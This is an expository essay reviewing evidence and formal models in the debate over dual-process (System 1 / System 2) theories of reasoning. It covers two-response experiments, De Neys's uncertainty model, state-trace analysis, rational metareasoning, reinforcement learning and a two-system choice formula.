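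The test needs conflict problems, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, since nobody doubts that adults can answer 2 + 2 by intuition. De Neys gives the example of two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The chance of winning is 10 percent with the small tray and 9 percent with the large one, yet people often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. The traditional explanation assumes exclusivity, meaning that intuition can't produce the correct answer, so anyone who chooses the small tray must have deliberated.

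Dual-process theorists also assumed that, in problems of morality and cooperation, people need slow thinking to make one of the two choices. When killing one person would save five, they attributed the choice to save the five to deliberation and the refusal to kill to intuition. They disagreed about cooperation. Some thought that people need deliberation to restrain their selfish impulses, and others that people are generous by impulse and become selfish once they have time to work out what is in their interest.

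### Deadlines and loads

The early results fitted the prediction. People who gave the supposedly deliberate answer tended to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and deadlines and cognitive loads often made that answer rarer. The correlations are weak evidence. Education, for example, might make people both more reflective and more familiar with the rules of probability, in which case reflection may not contribute to the answer. The experiments are better evidence, but larger ones found small effects.

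Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, gave 1,706 people problems built on six statistical biases, including the neglect of totals that draws people to the large tray. They prompted some participants to answer fast and others to think slowly. De Neys gives the average accuracy as 62 percent without time pressure and 52 percent with it. Lawson and colleagues compare the difference between the fast and slow conditions to a difference of one point on the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test. If nobody did better by answering fast, then roughly one in six of the correct answers given without time pressure depended on the extra time.

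A small average effect can hide a large effect on some people. Time pressure should hurt only people who know a rule but need time to apply it, because those who know it very well can apply it at once and those who never learned it will fail however long they think. Lawson and colleagues therefore checked beforehand whether each participant could use the relevant rule on an easy problem with no tempting wrong answer. They concluded that System 2 needs suitable knowledge as well as time.

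The fast condition had a prompt but no time limit, so some participants may have done the sum anyway. On a problem with two options, such as the trays, people who guess are right half the time. The 52 percent therefore doesn't measure the share of problems that people can solve by intuition.

The effects on cooperation are smaller still. In *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 91 experiments, David Rand found that people were 3.1 percentage points more cooperative when experimenters pushed them towards intuition. Johannesson, Tinghög and colleagues (2020) pooled 82 experiments and found an overall effect, but they could not detect one after excluding the six experiments that prompted people to rely on emotion.

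One of the best-known experiments on the subject, published by Rand and two colleagues in 2012, found that people under time pressure contributed 8.6 percentage points more than people who had to wait. In 21 preregistered replications, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 points less. However, about two thirds of them missed the deadline, a common problem in such experiments. If analysts keep the slow responders, as they did here, many of the "intuitive" answers come from people who had time to think. If analysts drop the slow responders, the two groups are no longer comparable, because the people who remain are unusually quick.

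Some recent experimenters still favour the traditional account. People tend to say that someone who foresaw a harmful side effect brought it about intentionally, but they don't say this about a helpful side effect. Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Process model*, asked people for such judgments with and without a memory load, and added a deadline in a second study. The load made people less inclined to call helpful side effects intentional, and people took longer over the helpful cases than the harmful ones. Zucchelli and colleagues concluded that System 2 handles the helpful cases and System 1 the harmful ones. The load result is odd evidence for System 2, because the load made people more likely to deny intention, which Zucchelli and colleagues class as the logical answer. People may also take longer over a question just because it is harder,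 however many systems they have.

### Answering twice

Comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one doesn't show whether a particular person who solved the problem at leisure could have solved it at once. In 2011, Valerie Thompson and two colleagues introduced a method that does, known as the two-response procedure. Each participant answers every problem twice. *Adieu Bias*, a 2024 study of French speakers, used a typical version:

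1. The participant briefly sees a 3 × 3 grid with dots in four of its squares and has to remember the pattern.
2. The problem appears, and she has three seconds to give the first answer that comes to mind. Earlier testing had shown that people need about this long just to read the problem, move the mouse and click.
3. She picks out the dot pattern from four alternatives.
4. The same problem appears again. She can take as long as she likes and then gives her final answer.

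Four outcomes are possible:

| First answer | Final answer | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | She never found the solution |
| Wrong | Right | Deliberation corrected her intuition |
| Right | Right | Her intuition was already correct |
| Right | Wrong | Deliberation led her astray |

If exclusivity is true, almost everyone who ends with the correct answer should have started with a wrong one. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, ran seven studies of this kind on the bat-and-ball problem, the standard example of a correction. Many of the people whose final answer was correct (5 cents) had already given that answer under the deadline and load.

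Researchers disagree about how many correct answers people reach without reflection. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives rough figures for Bago and De Neys's work on logical reasoning. Participants were right straight away about 30 percent of the time and corrected a wrong first answer about 10 percent of the time, so about three in four correct final answers had been correct from the start. The psychologist Nick Byrd instead asked people to think aloud. In his blog post *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, he puts the rate of correct answers without reflection at 20 to 80 percent, with the highest rates on the bat-and-ball problem.

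Researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. According to De Neys, most people who end up choosing to save the five, or to keep the money for themselves, make the same choice at the first attempt. Discussing tests of conditional inference and base rates, Thompson and colleagues (2018) note that people can also respect logic and probability under severe time pressure.

Much of the advantage of more able people exists before they start to deliberate. Theorists had taken these people's better scores as a sign that they are better at overriding their intuitions. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys used the procedure in *The smart intuitor* and found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.22 with the tendency to correct a wrong first answer and at 0.44 with getting the first answer right.

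Bago and De Neys think that people who already have the answer use the extra time to verify it. De Neys adds that people could usually explain their correct final answers but often struggled to explain correct first answers. Those first answers may come from a cruder process. In deductive problems, for instance, some researchers suspect that people respond to surface features that usually accompany a valid argument, without assessing its validity. If so, two quite different processes can produce the same answer, which is compatible with dual-process theory but not with exclusivity.

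Practice can give some people the correct intuition. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, gave participants 100 variants of the puzzle. When participants learned to avoid the error, the insight was as likely to come in their first, hurried answer as in their second.

### Doubts about the early correct answers

Some correct first answers must be lucky guesses. Suppose 40 people in 100 can solve a two-option problem only by deliberating, and they guess when they have no time. About 20 of them will be right at first and all 40 at the end, so half of the correct final answers will look intuitive although none was. But luck probably doesn't explain most of the results. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) found that people gave their correct first answers quickly and with high confidence, which people who are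 guessing don't usually do.

Meyer and Frederick's *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023) reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mainly on the bat-and-ball problem. An appendix reassesses the evidence that people solve the problem intuitively. According to Byrd, Meyer and Frederick accept that some people solve it without reflection but are not convinced that most solvers do.

Their main results also count against the traditional account. Even after the experimenters told people that 10 cents was wrong, close to half of the online participants gave it again. Many stood by it when they saw simple arithmetic that contradicted it. On the traditional account, people keep making this error because they don't stop to think, but these people had good reason to stop, and thinking didn't help them.

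Other methods give mixed results. *Slower is not always better* (2017) found that correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem took longer than the answer of 10 cents, as the traditional account predicts. There was no such difference on the other two questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* (2024) reports 87 percent accuracy on problems of the bat-and-ball type when students worked on paper and 68 percent when they worked under time pressure. That is a bigger drop than Lawson and colleagues found, although the loss of pen and paper may account for part of it. (It is also a reminder that a population with plenty of practice in algebra can do well on this puzzle even in a hurry.)

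Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, review the think-aloud research and find a similar disagreement. In one study, most people who solved problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test stated the correct answer from the outset. In two newer studies, which used verbal puzzles, most correct answers involved reflection and most wrong ones did not. One puzzle asks what you would light first if you entered a dark room with a single match, an oil lamp, a newspaper and some wood. The answer is the match. Solving a puzzle like this depends on noticing a trick, and people may have had too little practice for the answer to be automatic. The share of intuitive solutions probably varies a great deal with the problem, so there is probably no general figure.

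### Whether people notice the conflict

While the two-response procedure concerns people who answer correctly, conflict detection studies test whether people who answer incorrectly have any sense of the correct answer. The experimenter compares a conflict problem with a control problem in which intuition and logic agree. In the control version of the marble problem, the large tray has 11 red marbles instead of nine, so it has both more red marbles and the better odds, 11 percent against 10.

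Someone who only counts red marbles should treat the conflict and control problems alike, but in most studies people don't. Those who wrongly choose the large tray in the conflict problem take longer and feel less confident than they do on the control problem. De Neys reports that this also happens under deadlines and cognitive load, and infers that the odds affect people intuitively even when they choose by the number of red marbles. In *Fast and slow thinking*, Bago, Frey and colleagues found electrical signs of early sensitivity to conflict in the brain, using problems in which a stereotype suggests one answer and the proportions of a group suggest another.

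But several studies, two of which De Neys cites, found no such sensitivity. People can also be slightly less sure of a wrong answer than of an easy right one and still be much too sure of it. Ball and Richardson describe four studies by André Mata in which people who gave the tempting wrong answer were generally overconfident, apparently because they didn't realise there was another answer to consider.

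Sensitivity to conflict also need not be sensitivity to logic. Ball and Richardson's review describes a version of a well-known problem in which a group contains 995 lawyers and five engineers, and one member, Dan, sounds like an engineer. Dan is more likely to be a lawyer, because nearly everyone in the group is. The experimenters then told participants that the psychologists had picked two lawyers and two engineers to interview, which makes the 995 irrelevant. The 995 still affected people's speed and confidence. They were responding to a large number that conflicted with Dan's description, whether or not it was relevant.

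In experiments covered by the same review, Valerjev and Dujmović set one stereotype against another and found that this conflict also slowed people down and lowered their confidence. So the marble result shows that two considerations influence people who choose the large tray, but not that one of them is an intuitive grasp of probability.

### No line between intuition and deliberation

All of these experiments assume that the deadline and the load prevent deliberation, but nobody can show that they do. A defender of exclusivity can always say that people who answered correctly within three seconds had deliberated in that time. De Neys accepts this and concludes that no experiment can rule out exclusivity completely, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how short a deadline or how heavy a load is enough to prevent deliberation.

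He replies that the two-response studies are at least as strict as the studies theorists once cited in favour of exclusivity. The older studies used a deadline or a cognitive load, and the newer ones combine them. Shortening the deadline and increasing the load typically doesn't change the results.

Experimenters can limit people's time and attention only so far. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, used the two-response procedure to study how people judge fast and slow thinkers. In the first study, they gave people six seconds for the first judgment and a pattern of four crosses to remember. In the second, they gave people 5.5 seconds and five crosses in a larger grid. They excluded five of 240 participants from the first study and 43 of 240 from the second. Under even stricter limits, people would not have time to read the question.

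A deadline may not show whether a correct first answer came from intuition or deliberation. If the correct first answers disappeared when the experimenter cut the deadline to one second, De Neys could still call them intuitive, because he thinks that intuitions take time to build up and the correct one might not have formed yet. And if deliberation is a chain of automatic steps, as Sotala suggested, a chain of one or two steps would fit easily into three seconds. It isn't clear whether to call such a short chain intuition or deliberation.

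*Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (Sundh, Millroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to distinguish calculation from judgment by feel without timing people, using the pattern of their errors. A person who calculates gives exactly the answer that her rule produces, while a person who judges by feel gives answers that scatter around some value. The paper's model estimates how many of a person's answers are of each kind. This works for estimates, such as the value of a house. It wouldn't work for the bat-and-ball problem, where the intuitive answer is a precise 10 cents.

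### How people know when to deliberate

Because experiments can't settle the matter, De Neys bases much of his case on a conceptual argument about how people switch from fast to slow thinking. The switch is easy to explain when no answer comes to mind or when something surprises them. It is hard to explain what would make a person deliberate when she has an appealing wrong answer and no feedback.

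On the usual default-interventionist account, System 2 monitors the answers of System 1 and steps in when it detects a conflict. But to notice that "choose the large tray" conflicts with the odds, System 2 would have to work out the odds. If only deliberation can do that, then System 2 must already be running in order to discover that it should start. De Neys considers several ways out:

- **Low-effort monitoring.** Perhaps Kahneman's System 2 can notice the conflict while it idles. De Neys says that either this idle mode can produce the correct answer, in which case the answer doesn't need effort and everyone should be able to reach it, or it can't, in which case it has nothing to compare the intuition with.
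- **A third system.** Evans and the psychologist Olivier Houdé have proposed a separate process that compares the outputs of the other two. It would still need an output from System 2, so System 2 would still have to run first.
- **Parallel running.** In Sloman's theory both systems start together, so no switch is necessary. This wastes effort on all the problems that intuition can handle. And if System 1 waits to learn whether System 2 agrees, people lose the benefit of fast thinking, while if it doesn't wait, nothing detects the conflict in time.
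- **No switch at all.** Perhaps people never notice the need to deliberate and simply go with their intuition. De Neys grants that this is consistent. But some people do solve these problems unprompted, and the account can't explain how.

The argument against low-effort monitoring seems too quick, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A person who checks the answer 10 cents gets a total of $1.20 and knows that she is wrong, but she still doesn't know that the ball costs 5 cents. A low-effort check could therefore lead to a high-effort search. De Neys could still ask what prompts the check, since many people never make it. In a theory by Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson, which Ball and Richardson summarise, a weak feeling of rightness prompts it, and a person can have that feeling without knowing the correct answer.

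### De Neys's model

De Neys's own solution is to let System 1 make the switch, and to drop exclusivity so that it has something to base the decision on. The marble problem can set off two intuitions, "large" because of the number of red marbles and "small" because of the odds. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and the strength can rise and fall over time. System 1 automatically registers how close the two strengths are, which gives a measure of uncertainty:

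*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

Deliberation starts when *U* passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and a person's intuition for "large" has strength 0.9 and her intuition for "small" has strength 0.3. Then *U* = 0.4, and she chooses the large tray without deliberating. If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.6, *U* = 0.9 and she starts to deliberate.

Deliberation then changes the strengths. She might remember how fractions work and suppress "large" to 0.3, which lowers *U* to 0.7, so she stops and chooses the small tray. She might instead look for a reason to prefer "large", find one that satisfies her, and raise its strength to 0.95. *U* then falls to 0.65, and she stops with the wrong answer. Or she might look for a reason and fail, so that "large" drops to 0.65, *U* rises to 0.95, and she goes on thinking. Most dual-process theories offer little explanation of why people stop deliberating.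 In this one, they stop when *U* falls far enough.

The model also accounts for the conflict detection results. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.4, *U* is 0.6, so the person chooses the large tray but with more doubt than on the control problem. And the model explains why correct first answers are common in some people and rare in others. De Neys thinks correct intuitions come mostly from practice, as Shiffrin and Schneider's automatic responses did. Adults have met fractions at school, and some have practised them more than others. He admits that there is little direct evidence yet for this claim about development.

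The formula is provisional. It gives two weak intuitions of 0.1 each the same maximum uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9. To correct this, De Neys suggests multiplying *U* by both strengths, which would give the weak pair 0.01 and the strong pair 0.81. But this correction creates a worse problem. When no intuition comes to mind, both strengths are 0, so *U* would also be 0. A person would then never deliberate about a completely new problem, although everyone agrees that such problems require deliberation.

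### Objections to the model

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published De Neys's article with a set of commentaries. One objection is that researchers no longer assume exclusivity. Thompson and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that, according to Evans and Stanovich, logical answers aren't tied to Type 2 processing on every task. This is a fair point about Evans and Stanovich's definitions, but it doesn't defend their explanations, because anyone who says that people solve the bat-and-ball problem by overriding "10 cents" is assuming that the correct answer didn't come to mind at first.

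Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, object to the framework as a whole. They argue that starting with System 1 and letting System 2 intervene restricts the models psychologists can build, and that De Neys's repairs make the theory less parsimonious and harder to falsify. The worry about falsifiability is serious. Under the model, a person who quickly chooses the large tray had a much stronger intuition for it, and a person who hesitates had two intuitions of similar strength. The model can therefore fit either result unless researchers measure the strengths in some other way. They could try to do this by, for instance, training people on fractions and predicting in advance how many more would choose the small tray in their first, hurried answer.

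The model also weakens the argument that led to it. When only one intuition comes to mind, De Neys sets *U* to 1 minus its strength, so a weak System 1 intuition triggers System 2 without any hint of the correct answer. A theorist who believes in exclusivity could use this rule to explain how people switch to System 2. The switch would be unreliable, because a strong wrong intuition such as "10 cents" would not trigger it, but people are also unreliable on these problems. The switch problem therefore doesn't refute exclusivity, and the best evidence against exclusivity remains the correct answers that people give under a deadline and cognitive load.

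De Neys doesn't claim to have shown that there are two kinds of process. He says his criticisms apply equally to single-process theories, and little in the model prevents a single-process theorist from adopting it. Sherman and Klein recommend testing how far each process has the features of System 1 or System 2, instead of deciding this in advance.

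## Mathematical models of how many systems there are

A single process could do worse when short of time or attention, so the fact that people reason differently under those conditions doesn't show that they have two systems. Several researchers have tried to make the question precise with mathematics. Some test whether a single hidden quantity could produce the experimental results. Others calculate how many ways of deciding it would benefit a mind to have, or write down two procedures for learning or choosing and check whether people's choices fit them.

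### One hidden quantity or two

In a 2005 experiment, Evans and Curtis-Holmes asked people to judge whether arguments were valid, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, people paid less attention to whether an argument was valid and more to whether its conclusion was believable. They concluded that time pressure had reduced Type 2 processing and made people rely more on Type 1. Evans and Stanovich cite the experiment as evidence for two types of processing.

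As Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) point out in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, this inference assumes that equal changes in the percentage of arguments accepted reflect equal changes in the hidden process, which is probably false because percentages stop at 0 and 100. Suppose acceptance rises with the felt strength of an argument along an S-shaped curve. A one-unit increase in strength might raise acceptance from 50 to 73 percent in the middle of the curve but only from 88 to 95 percent near the top. Someone who looked only at the percentages would see a large effect and a small one, and might propose a second process to explain the difference.

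State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, makes a much weaker assumption. Each measure must rise, by any amount, or stay the same when the hidden quantity increases. If one quantity drives both measures, a condition with more of that quantity can't score lower on either. A graph of one measure against the other should therefore be a single curve that never turns down.

The invented figures below show the percentage of arguments people accept. The two data sets are identical under time pressure and differ only without it.

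| Argument | Under pressure (both sets) | Without pressure, set A | Without pressure, set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, unbelievable | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Invalid, believable | 75 | 60 | 45 |
| Valid, believable | 85 | 90 | 90 |

In set A, validity raises acceptance by 30 points without time pressure but by only 10 with it, while believability raises acceptance by 40 points without time pressure and by 50 with it. This resembles the pattern that Evans and Curtis-Holmes found, yet a single hidden quantity can explain it, because the four kinds of argument have the same order of acceptance in both conditions. For example, if the arguments have strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, people accept stronger arguments more often whether or not they are under time pressure.

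A single quantity can't explain Set B. Under pressure, people accept more of the invalid, believable arguments than of the valid, unbelievable ones (75 percent against 35). Without pressure, they accept fewer (45 percent against 65). If each kind of argument had a single strength, people would accept the stronger kind more often in both conditions.

Evans and Curtis-Holmes's actual results resembled set A, with four points very close to a rising curve. Stephens and colleagues ran a statistical version of the test on 16 data sets from nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited. Most of the papers didn't report how much people's scores varied, so they tried three values for the standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a value of 0.10, six of the 16 tests showed more than one hidden quantity, but none did with 0.20 or 0.30. The smallest value is probably too low, since two of the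 papers that did report standard deviations had averages of 0.15 and 0.25.

The six positive results came from three papers. One compared people with large and small working memories, one compared logic experts with beginners, and one tested people on Wason's card task with and without time pressure. Dual-process theorists might benefit from repeating those experiments.

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, compared specific one-process and two-process models. They used data in which people judged arguments by deduction (does the conclusion have to be true?) and by induction (is it likely to be true?). Dual-process theorists think that these judgments rely on different mechanisms, but a person could make both by comparing a single quantity, the strength of the argument, with two thresholds. If an argument has a strength of 6, and the threshold is 4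 for "likely" and 7 for "has to be true", the person will call the conclusion likely but not certain. This single-strength model was the only testable model that fitted all three collections of data, and the analysis rejected every testable model with two dimensions of strength. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, ran three experiments and also concluded that one process can explain both judgments.

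Their method, signed difference analysis, uses only the directions in which scores change. Matroid Union's *Signed difference analysis*, by a mathematician who works with Dunn, explains it with two test-takers, Maria and Fred. If a single skill determines scores on several tests, Maria can't beat Fred on one test and lose to him on another. Models with more parameters rule out much less, so they are harder to test. A similar one-process model of memory, with two thresholds and four measures, rules out only two of the 81 possible patterns of rises, falls and ties. A one-process model may therefore pass the test mainly because it is hard to refute, and the failure of the two-dimensional models is the more informative result.

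### What the test can't count

Stephens, Matzke and Hayes also reanalysed 63 data sets on how people learn categories, and most were consistent with one hidden quantity. The studies had supported COVIS, a theory with two learning systems. One system uses working memory to try out rules that people can put into words, such as "wide bars belong in category A". The other gradually learns from feedback, and handles categories that depend on a hard-to-describe combination of features, such as width and angle.

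One of the theory's originators, Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, replied that a single rising curve is compatible with any number of hidden quantities. Set A illustrates this. Its figures fit a formula with two quantities exactly:

acceptance under pressure = 25 + 10 × validity + 50 × believability
acceptance without pressure = 20 + 30 × validity + 40 × believability

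where each quantity is either 0 or 1. Deliberation triples the weight of validity, as a dual-process theorist would expect, but the order of the four arguments doesn't change because believability still matters more. In set B, validity matters more than believability when people have time (45 points against 25), which reverses the order. State-trace analysis can therefore miss a second process unless it is strong enough to change the order.

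More conditions would help the test detect the second quantity. Suppose the experimenter adds invalid arguments with slightly believable conclusions, and sets their believability at 0.25. By the formula, people accept 37.5 percent of these under pressure and 30 percent without it, compared with 35 percent and 50 percent of valid, unbelievable arguments. Pressure reverses which kind of argument people accept more often, so the points can't lie on one rising curve, and the test would detect the second quantity. Evans and Curtis-Holmes had only four conditions, which Stephens and colleagues acknowledge may have been too few.

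Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, describe three ways in which a model with several hidden quantities can produce a single curve however many conditions there are:

- The experimental conditions change only one of the quantities.
- The conditions change several quantities, but these always affect the two measures in the same way.
- The conditions change several quantities in step with one another.

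They argue that the last two need special relationships, which become less plausible as more kinds of experiment produce single curves.

Ashby also objects that the method counts adjustable parameters, not systems. A single system with two parameters can produce data like set B, and two systems can produce a single curve if only one parameter varies. Dunn and colleagues had already conceded that no statistical procedure can count systems, because psychologists haven't defined "system" well enough. Ashby complains that Stephens and colleagues would have preferred one system whatever they found, since they called it simpler when the data fitted one curve and said that a single system with two parameters could explain the rest. This is a fair objection to the claim that one system is enough, but it doesn't support the claim that the original experiments had shown two.

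Ashby argues that psychologists should judge the studies together. One toss that lands heads is almost no evidence that a coin is biased, but 63 heads in a row would suggest that it is. However, this reasoning works only if each study favours two systems at least slightly. If a single process measured on an uneven scale would produce the same results just as often, 63 studies are no better evidence for two systems than one study is.

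Ashby's stronger argument is that COVIS predicted the direction of the effects in advance. Delaying feedback should interfere more with learning categories that are hard to describe, while a memory load should interfere more with learning verbal rules. If both predictions hold against the same baseline, state-trace analysis can detect the difference between the two effects. Suppose people normally score 80 percent on both tasks. With delayed feedback they score 78 percent on the rule task and 65 percent on the other, and with a memory load they score 65 and 78. Compared with delayed feedback, the load lowers the rule score and raises the other, which a change in a single underlying quantity can't do. An experiment with both conditions would be a much better test than two experiments with one each.

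Averaging across learners can also make one hidden quantity look like two. Dunn and others found two when they delayed the feedback, but when a later analysis separated good learners from poor ones, one was enough to explain the results. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes say in *State-trace analysis* (2020) that Ashby misunderstood parts of the method.

### How many methods would be best

Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, ask how many systems a mind ought to have. More methods let a person match the effort to the problem, but choosing among the methods takes time and effort too. A simplified version of the quantity to maximise, for a set of methods *M*, is

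*V*(*M*) = average over problems of [payoff − effort of the best method in *M*] − cost of choosing among the methods in *M*

For example, suppose a right answer earns 10 points. A person could answer quickly and lose no points for effort, think briefly and lose 2, or think at length and lose 5 but always get the right answer. The table gives the average score after subtracting the points lost for effort in an invented environment.

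| Problem | How common | Quick answer | Brief thought | Long thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Medium | 10% | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Hard | 40% | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The best single method is brief thought, which earns 0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.5 points on average. The best pair is quick answers and long thought, which earns 7.0 if the person always uses the better one. All three methods together earn 7.2. The best number depends on how much each extra method adds to the cost of choosing:

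- At 2 points per extra method, the totals are 5.5, 5.0 and 3.2, so one method is best.
- At 1 point, they are 5.5, 6.0 and 5.2, so two are best.
- At 0.1 points, they are 5.5, 6.9 and 7.0, so three are best.

The best number of systems also depends on how varied the problems are. If every problem were easy, quick answers alone would earn 9 points and a second method would add nothing. Milli and colleagues likewise find that the optimal number depends on how variable the environment is and how hard it is to decide which system to use. Under a plausible range of conditions, the best combination is a fast system that does no deliberation and a slower, more accurate one.

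Two is therefore a reasonable number of systems but not an inevitable one, and the best pair needn't include a System 1. If the three kinds of problem in the example were equally common, the best pair would be brief and long thought, which would earn 6.7 points, compared with 6.3 for quick answers and long thought.

The analysis also doesn't imply that the two systems work in different ways. An earlier paper, *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (Milli, Lieder and Griffiths, 2017), describes the systems as performing different amounts of computation. A person who always thought in the same way, but for either one second or one minute, would have two systems in this sense. A critic who thinks intuition and deliberation differ only in degree could therefore accept the whole argument.

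### Repeating what worked, or planning

Researchers on reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards and punishments, define two ways to decide more precisely. A model-free learner keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each action has been and repeats the best one. A model-based learner keeps a model of what leads to what and uses it to plan. In an example from Collins and Cockburn (2020), *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, a student finds a stand in the campus cafeteria with delicious samples from a new café. The next day, a model-free student returns to the cafeteria because going there was rewarding, while a model-based student works out where the café is and goes there. Planning adapts better to change but takes more computation, and Kool et al. (2018) describe the competition between habit and planning in terms of this trade-off.

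Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a two-step task to tell the strategies apart. In a simplified version, a person chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to a red room 70 percent of the time and a blue room 30 percent of the time, and option B does the reverse. In either room, she makes a second choice that may earn a reward. Suppose she chooses A, lands in the less likely blue room, and wins.

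A model-free learner raises the value of A. A common rule moves the old value part of the way towards the reward. If the values of A and B were both 0.5, the reward counts as 1, and the learner moves 40 percent of the way, then

new value of A = 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7

and she chooses A again. A model-based learner raises the value of the blue room to 0.7 instead and leaves the red room at 0.5. She then works out what each option is worth:

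A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
B: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64

She switches to B, which leads more reliably back to the blue room. After a win by the common route, both learners would repeat their choice, so only rare transitions distinguish them. Adults typically show a mixture of the two patterns.

The distinction between model-free and model-based learning is much clearer than the one between System 1 and System 2, and it has had successes. For example, the reward minus the expected value, which is the bracketed term in the update rule, closely matches bursts of activity in neurons that release dopamine. Even so, Collins and Cockburn warn against dividing people's choices into model-free and model-based ones.

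One problem is that either strategy can look like the other. Someone who has learned the habit "if the last win was in the blue room, choose B" will switch as a planner would, without planning. Someone who plans perfectly but has the probabilities the wrong way round will think that A usually leads to the blue room, so she will choose A again and look model-free. Planning also fails if a person loses track of the goal or makes a mistake along the way, so if children look less model-based than adults on this task, we can't tell from that alone which step they find hard. Some people may do neither and simply stay after a win and switch after a loss, which needs only a little working memory.

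The two strategies also overlap. Both have to turn an experience, such as eating a slice of apple, into a value. Neither specifies how to use the values, including how often to try an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. A planner can learn her model of the world from prediction errors, much as a model-free learner learns values, and can save effort by using stored values for the later steps of a plan. Brain recordings also show model-based information in signals that were supposed to be model-free.

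Working memory is perhaps the biggest problem for equating model-free learning with System 1. Collins and Cockburn think that the dopamine-based process is probably fairly slow, and that people who learn quickly in the laboratory are relying partly on working memory and on memories of particular events. A model-free formula may fit this quick learning well even if the learning depends partly on working memory, which is supposed to be the defining feature of System 2.

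The other supposed matches are also loose. Measures of model-based choice correlate with goal-directed behaviour, but researchers have had trouble linking model-free choice to habits. The formulas have no terms for emotion or for whether a person is aware of her reasons. Collins and Cockburn conclude that learning varies along many more than two dimensions, and recommend studying the components separately.

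### A formula with two systems in it

Economists have asked whether a model with two systems predicts choices that other models don't. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, propose that the probability of choosing option *x* from a set *S* is

*P*(*x*, *S*) = (1 − α) × *w*(*x*) / (sum of *w* over the options in *S*) + α × [1 if *x* is the best option in *S*, otherwise 0]

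With probability α, System 2 is in control and picks the option the person ranks highest. Otherwise, System 1 picks at random, with probabilities proportional to the options' attractiveness, *w*, which may reflect how familiar or noticeable they are.

Suppose that on reflection a person prefers fruit to crackers and crackers to chocolate, but that their attractiveness to System 1 is 1, 2 and 4 respectively. Let α be 0.3. She then picks fruit over crackers with probability 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3 = 0.53, and crackers over chocolate with probability 0.7 × 2/6 + 0.3 = 0.53, but fruit over chocolate with probability only 0.7 × 1/5 + 0.3 = 0.44. More often than not, she chooses fruit over crackers, crackers over chocolate, and chocolate over fruit. Neither system would produce this cycle alone, since System 2 would always favour fruit and System 1 would usually favour chocolate.

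Masatlioglu and Vu prove that an analyst can recover the ranking, the attractiveness values and α from people's choices when they are offered sets of two and three options. Their model fitted an existing dataset of choices between rewards at different times better than four standard models from economics, including the logit model, which resembles their System 1 on its own.

The formula makes distinctive predictions, but they don't depend on the idea of two systems. Masatlioglu and Vu note that α could be the probability that a person remembers which option was best, or that she follows a recommendation. The formula also doesn't distinguish between the default-interventionist and parallel-competitive accounts, because it includes the probability that System 2 wins but not how it wins. Experimenters could test the two-system interpretation by adding a memory load. If it is correct, the load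 should lower α and leave the ranking and the attractiveness values unchanged.

### Whether the question has an answer

De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, argues that psychologists should stop debating whether there are one or two kinds of process, because he finds no good evidence that could settle the matter. State-trace analysis supports his pessimism about behavioural evidence, because a single curve is compatible with two systems, and a more complicated pattern with one system that has two parameters.

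A recent experiment has the same difficulty. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, asked 128 people to choose the better of two stocks 60 times, using the predictions of four experts with known track records. They told about half the participants to decide quickly and intuitively and the rest to take their time and reflect. In one problem, the most accurate expert recommends both stocks. The second most accurate, who is right 79 percent of the time, recommends only stock B, while the other two, who are right 73 and 63 percent of the time, recommend only stock A. A participant who follows the best expert who distinguishes between the stocks will choose B, while one who weighs all the predictions properly will choose A.

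Forst and Glöckner compared simple rules of this kind with a network model, in which options and evidence strengthen or weaken each other until one option wins. The network model best fitted most people in both groups. Those who deliberated took longer and made better choices, but they were no more likely to use step-by-step rules. This is good evidence against the idea that deliberation on such problems means switching to explicit rules. In the theory behind the model, however, deliberation checks and adjusts the information the network uses. A dual-process theorist could call that a second process, while Forst and Glöckner see one process with different inputs. The choices alone can't show which view is right.

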